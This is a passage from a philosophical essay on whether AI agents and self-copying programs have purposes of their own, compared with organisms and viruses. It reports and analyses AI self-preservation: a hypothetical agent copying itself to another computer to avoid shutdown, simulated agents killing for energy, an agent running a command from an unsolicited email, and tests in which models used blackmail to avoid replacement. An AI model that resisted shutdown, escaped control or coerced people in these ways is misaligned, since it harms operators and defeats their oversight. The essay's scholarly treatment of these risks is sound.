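A system can depend on others and still meet the conditions. A tapeworm absorbs its host's sugar and uses it to build muscle and skin, which let it hold on and absorb more sugar. A maize plant grows leaves that feed its roots, and the roots supply the leaves with water. If the farmer stops tending the field, the plants already there will keep doing this for as long as they can. Organisms like these get food, shelter or transport from others but make the parts that use it, whereas the agent makes only some text and a few scripts.

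A virus is a better comparison. It has no metabolism, and it reproduces by getting a cell to make more viruses, much as the agent gets companies to run its chips. But the comparison gives little support to the claim that the agent maintains itself, because it is doubtful that a virus does. An organizational theorist could say that the infected cell makes the new viruses and that the virus only redirects the cell's activity.

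This verdict applies to present machines and could change. *A Matter of Time* treats purpose that comes from a system's own organization as one dimension among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine. A factory whose robots repaired one another, made new chips and built their own power supply would meet C2 for most of its parts, regardless of what its owners had built it to produce for sale.

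### Purpose in self-copying code

Functionalists would object that chips and power are irrelevant, because what matters is what a system does, not what it is made of. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, defends a view of this kind in *Survival*, a chapter of Antikythera's online book on intelligence. He agrees that life "can never be self-sufficient", because it needs matter and energy from outside. But he thinks life is a kind of computation, and that purpose comes with it.

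Agüera y Arcas begins with a bacterium that jointly models what it senses outside, its own internal state, and its actions. The model guides its behaviour, so the bacterium tends to do what the model predicts. If the model predicted death, the bacterium would act accordingly and die, and its model would be lost too. The models that remain are therefore ones that predict survival and help to bring it about. He concludes that staying alive is good by a standard that no teacher or designer supplied.

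He applies the same idea to an experiment called bff. It starts with a "soup" of short random programs that run in pairs and can overwrite each other. After a while, programs that copy themselves appear and take over the soup, even though nobody wrote them.

Self-copying programs are a better case for digital purpose than any language model. Their copying instructions are there because earlier ones made copies, so selectionists should grant them a function. The programs compete for limited space, which meets even Garson's stricter definition of a population. Organizational theorists who accept systems that span generations would also find it hard to deny these instructions a function. A self-copying program needs several instructions that do different jobs, and together they produce the next copy of each. If they stop copying, other programs will overwrite them.

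Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, reply that such a soup has heredity but no physical closure. In their own runs, the soup became much easier to compress when self-copying programs took over, as we would expect if it had filled with copies. But the computer keeps its memory intact whatever the programs do, and someone can pause the soup indefinitely without losing anything. They contrast the soup with clouds of electrically charged dust in a plasma, whose structures fall apart as soon as the flow of energy stops.

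Freezing can pause bacteria too, so the possibility of pausing isn't decisive. Hinrichs and colleagues have not measured the difference they describe, and they don't claim to have measured closure. They assign the soup zero physical closure because of the hardware it runs on. When they tried their three measures on two other systems, a convection pattern and a self-maintaining chemical pattern, two of the measures gave the opposite of the predicted result.

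Their better point is that the programs do nothing to maintain the memory that holds them. This matters only if a pattern cannot maintain itself while something else maintains its material. Barandiaran and Rama say that habits can, although habits need a living body. Unless they can explain why the supporting system has to be alive, they should take self-copying code seriously as a candidate for self-maintenance. Mossio and colleagues have more reason to reject it if they insist that a system produce its own material parts.

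Agüera y Arcas extends the idea of purpose too far. In a note to the Antikythera chapter, he also counts thermostats and cruise missiles as purposive. But a thermostat's behaviour doesn't help it survive, and a missile that works perfectly destroys itself, so neither has a purpose by his own argument from survival. The argument doesn't apply to language models either, because companies copy them for being useful to customers, and they don't copy themselves by writing text. Even for the bacterium, he infers that surviving is good from the fact that only survivors remain, and this inference needs the same missing premise as the organizational argument.

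### Survival as a means

A machine can also try to survive as a means to another goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a month-long analysis, and halfway through the agent finds an email about plans to shut it down. If it is good at planning, it may realize that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and copy itself to another computer. Steve Omohundro and Joseph Carlsmith, two writers on AI risk whom Masumori and Ikegami cite, have argued that systems with a wide range of goals might resist shutdown for this reason.

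Here the agent tries to survive because it has a goal. On the organizational account, an organism has its goals because pursuing them keeps it in existence, as finding sugar does for a bacterium. This difference could affect behaviour. If the company promised that another program would finish the analysis just as well, an agent that wanted to survive only so that the analysis would get done would no longer have a reason to resist. A hungry animal, however, would still need food even if another animal were going to eat.

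The agents that killed for energy in the simulation don't clearly fit either pattern. They hadn't been given a goal that surviving could help them achieve, and they did nothing to maintain the models they ran on. They may have just been continuing a story about scarcity the way people tend to write one, though the attacks harmed their victims whatever the cause.

A lack of intrinsic norms therefore doesn't make a system passive or safe. An agent that can plan, write code and spend money doesn't need a metabolism, or anything that plays the same role, to do harm. It can do harm by pursuing an entirely derived goal or by mistake. One of the OpenLife agents accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

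Jaeger argues that we should focus on the dangers of existing narrow AI because true agency is very unlikely to emerge in machines. He may be right about agency in his sense, but it doesn't follow that we can set aside the risk of a machine that resists its operators. That risk depends on what the machine can do and what its training has led it to pursue. Barandiaran and Almendros take a more careful position, denying that language models are agents but warning that people who dismiss them as mere statistics will overlook their real power.

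Giving machines norms of their own might not make them safer either. Masumori and colleagues suggest that an agent that depends on people for money, computing and recognition may have a reason to get along with them. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape control, but they were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them, so they don't treat this as a guarantee. An agent that really maintained itself would also need its operators less, so it would have less of this reason to cooperate.
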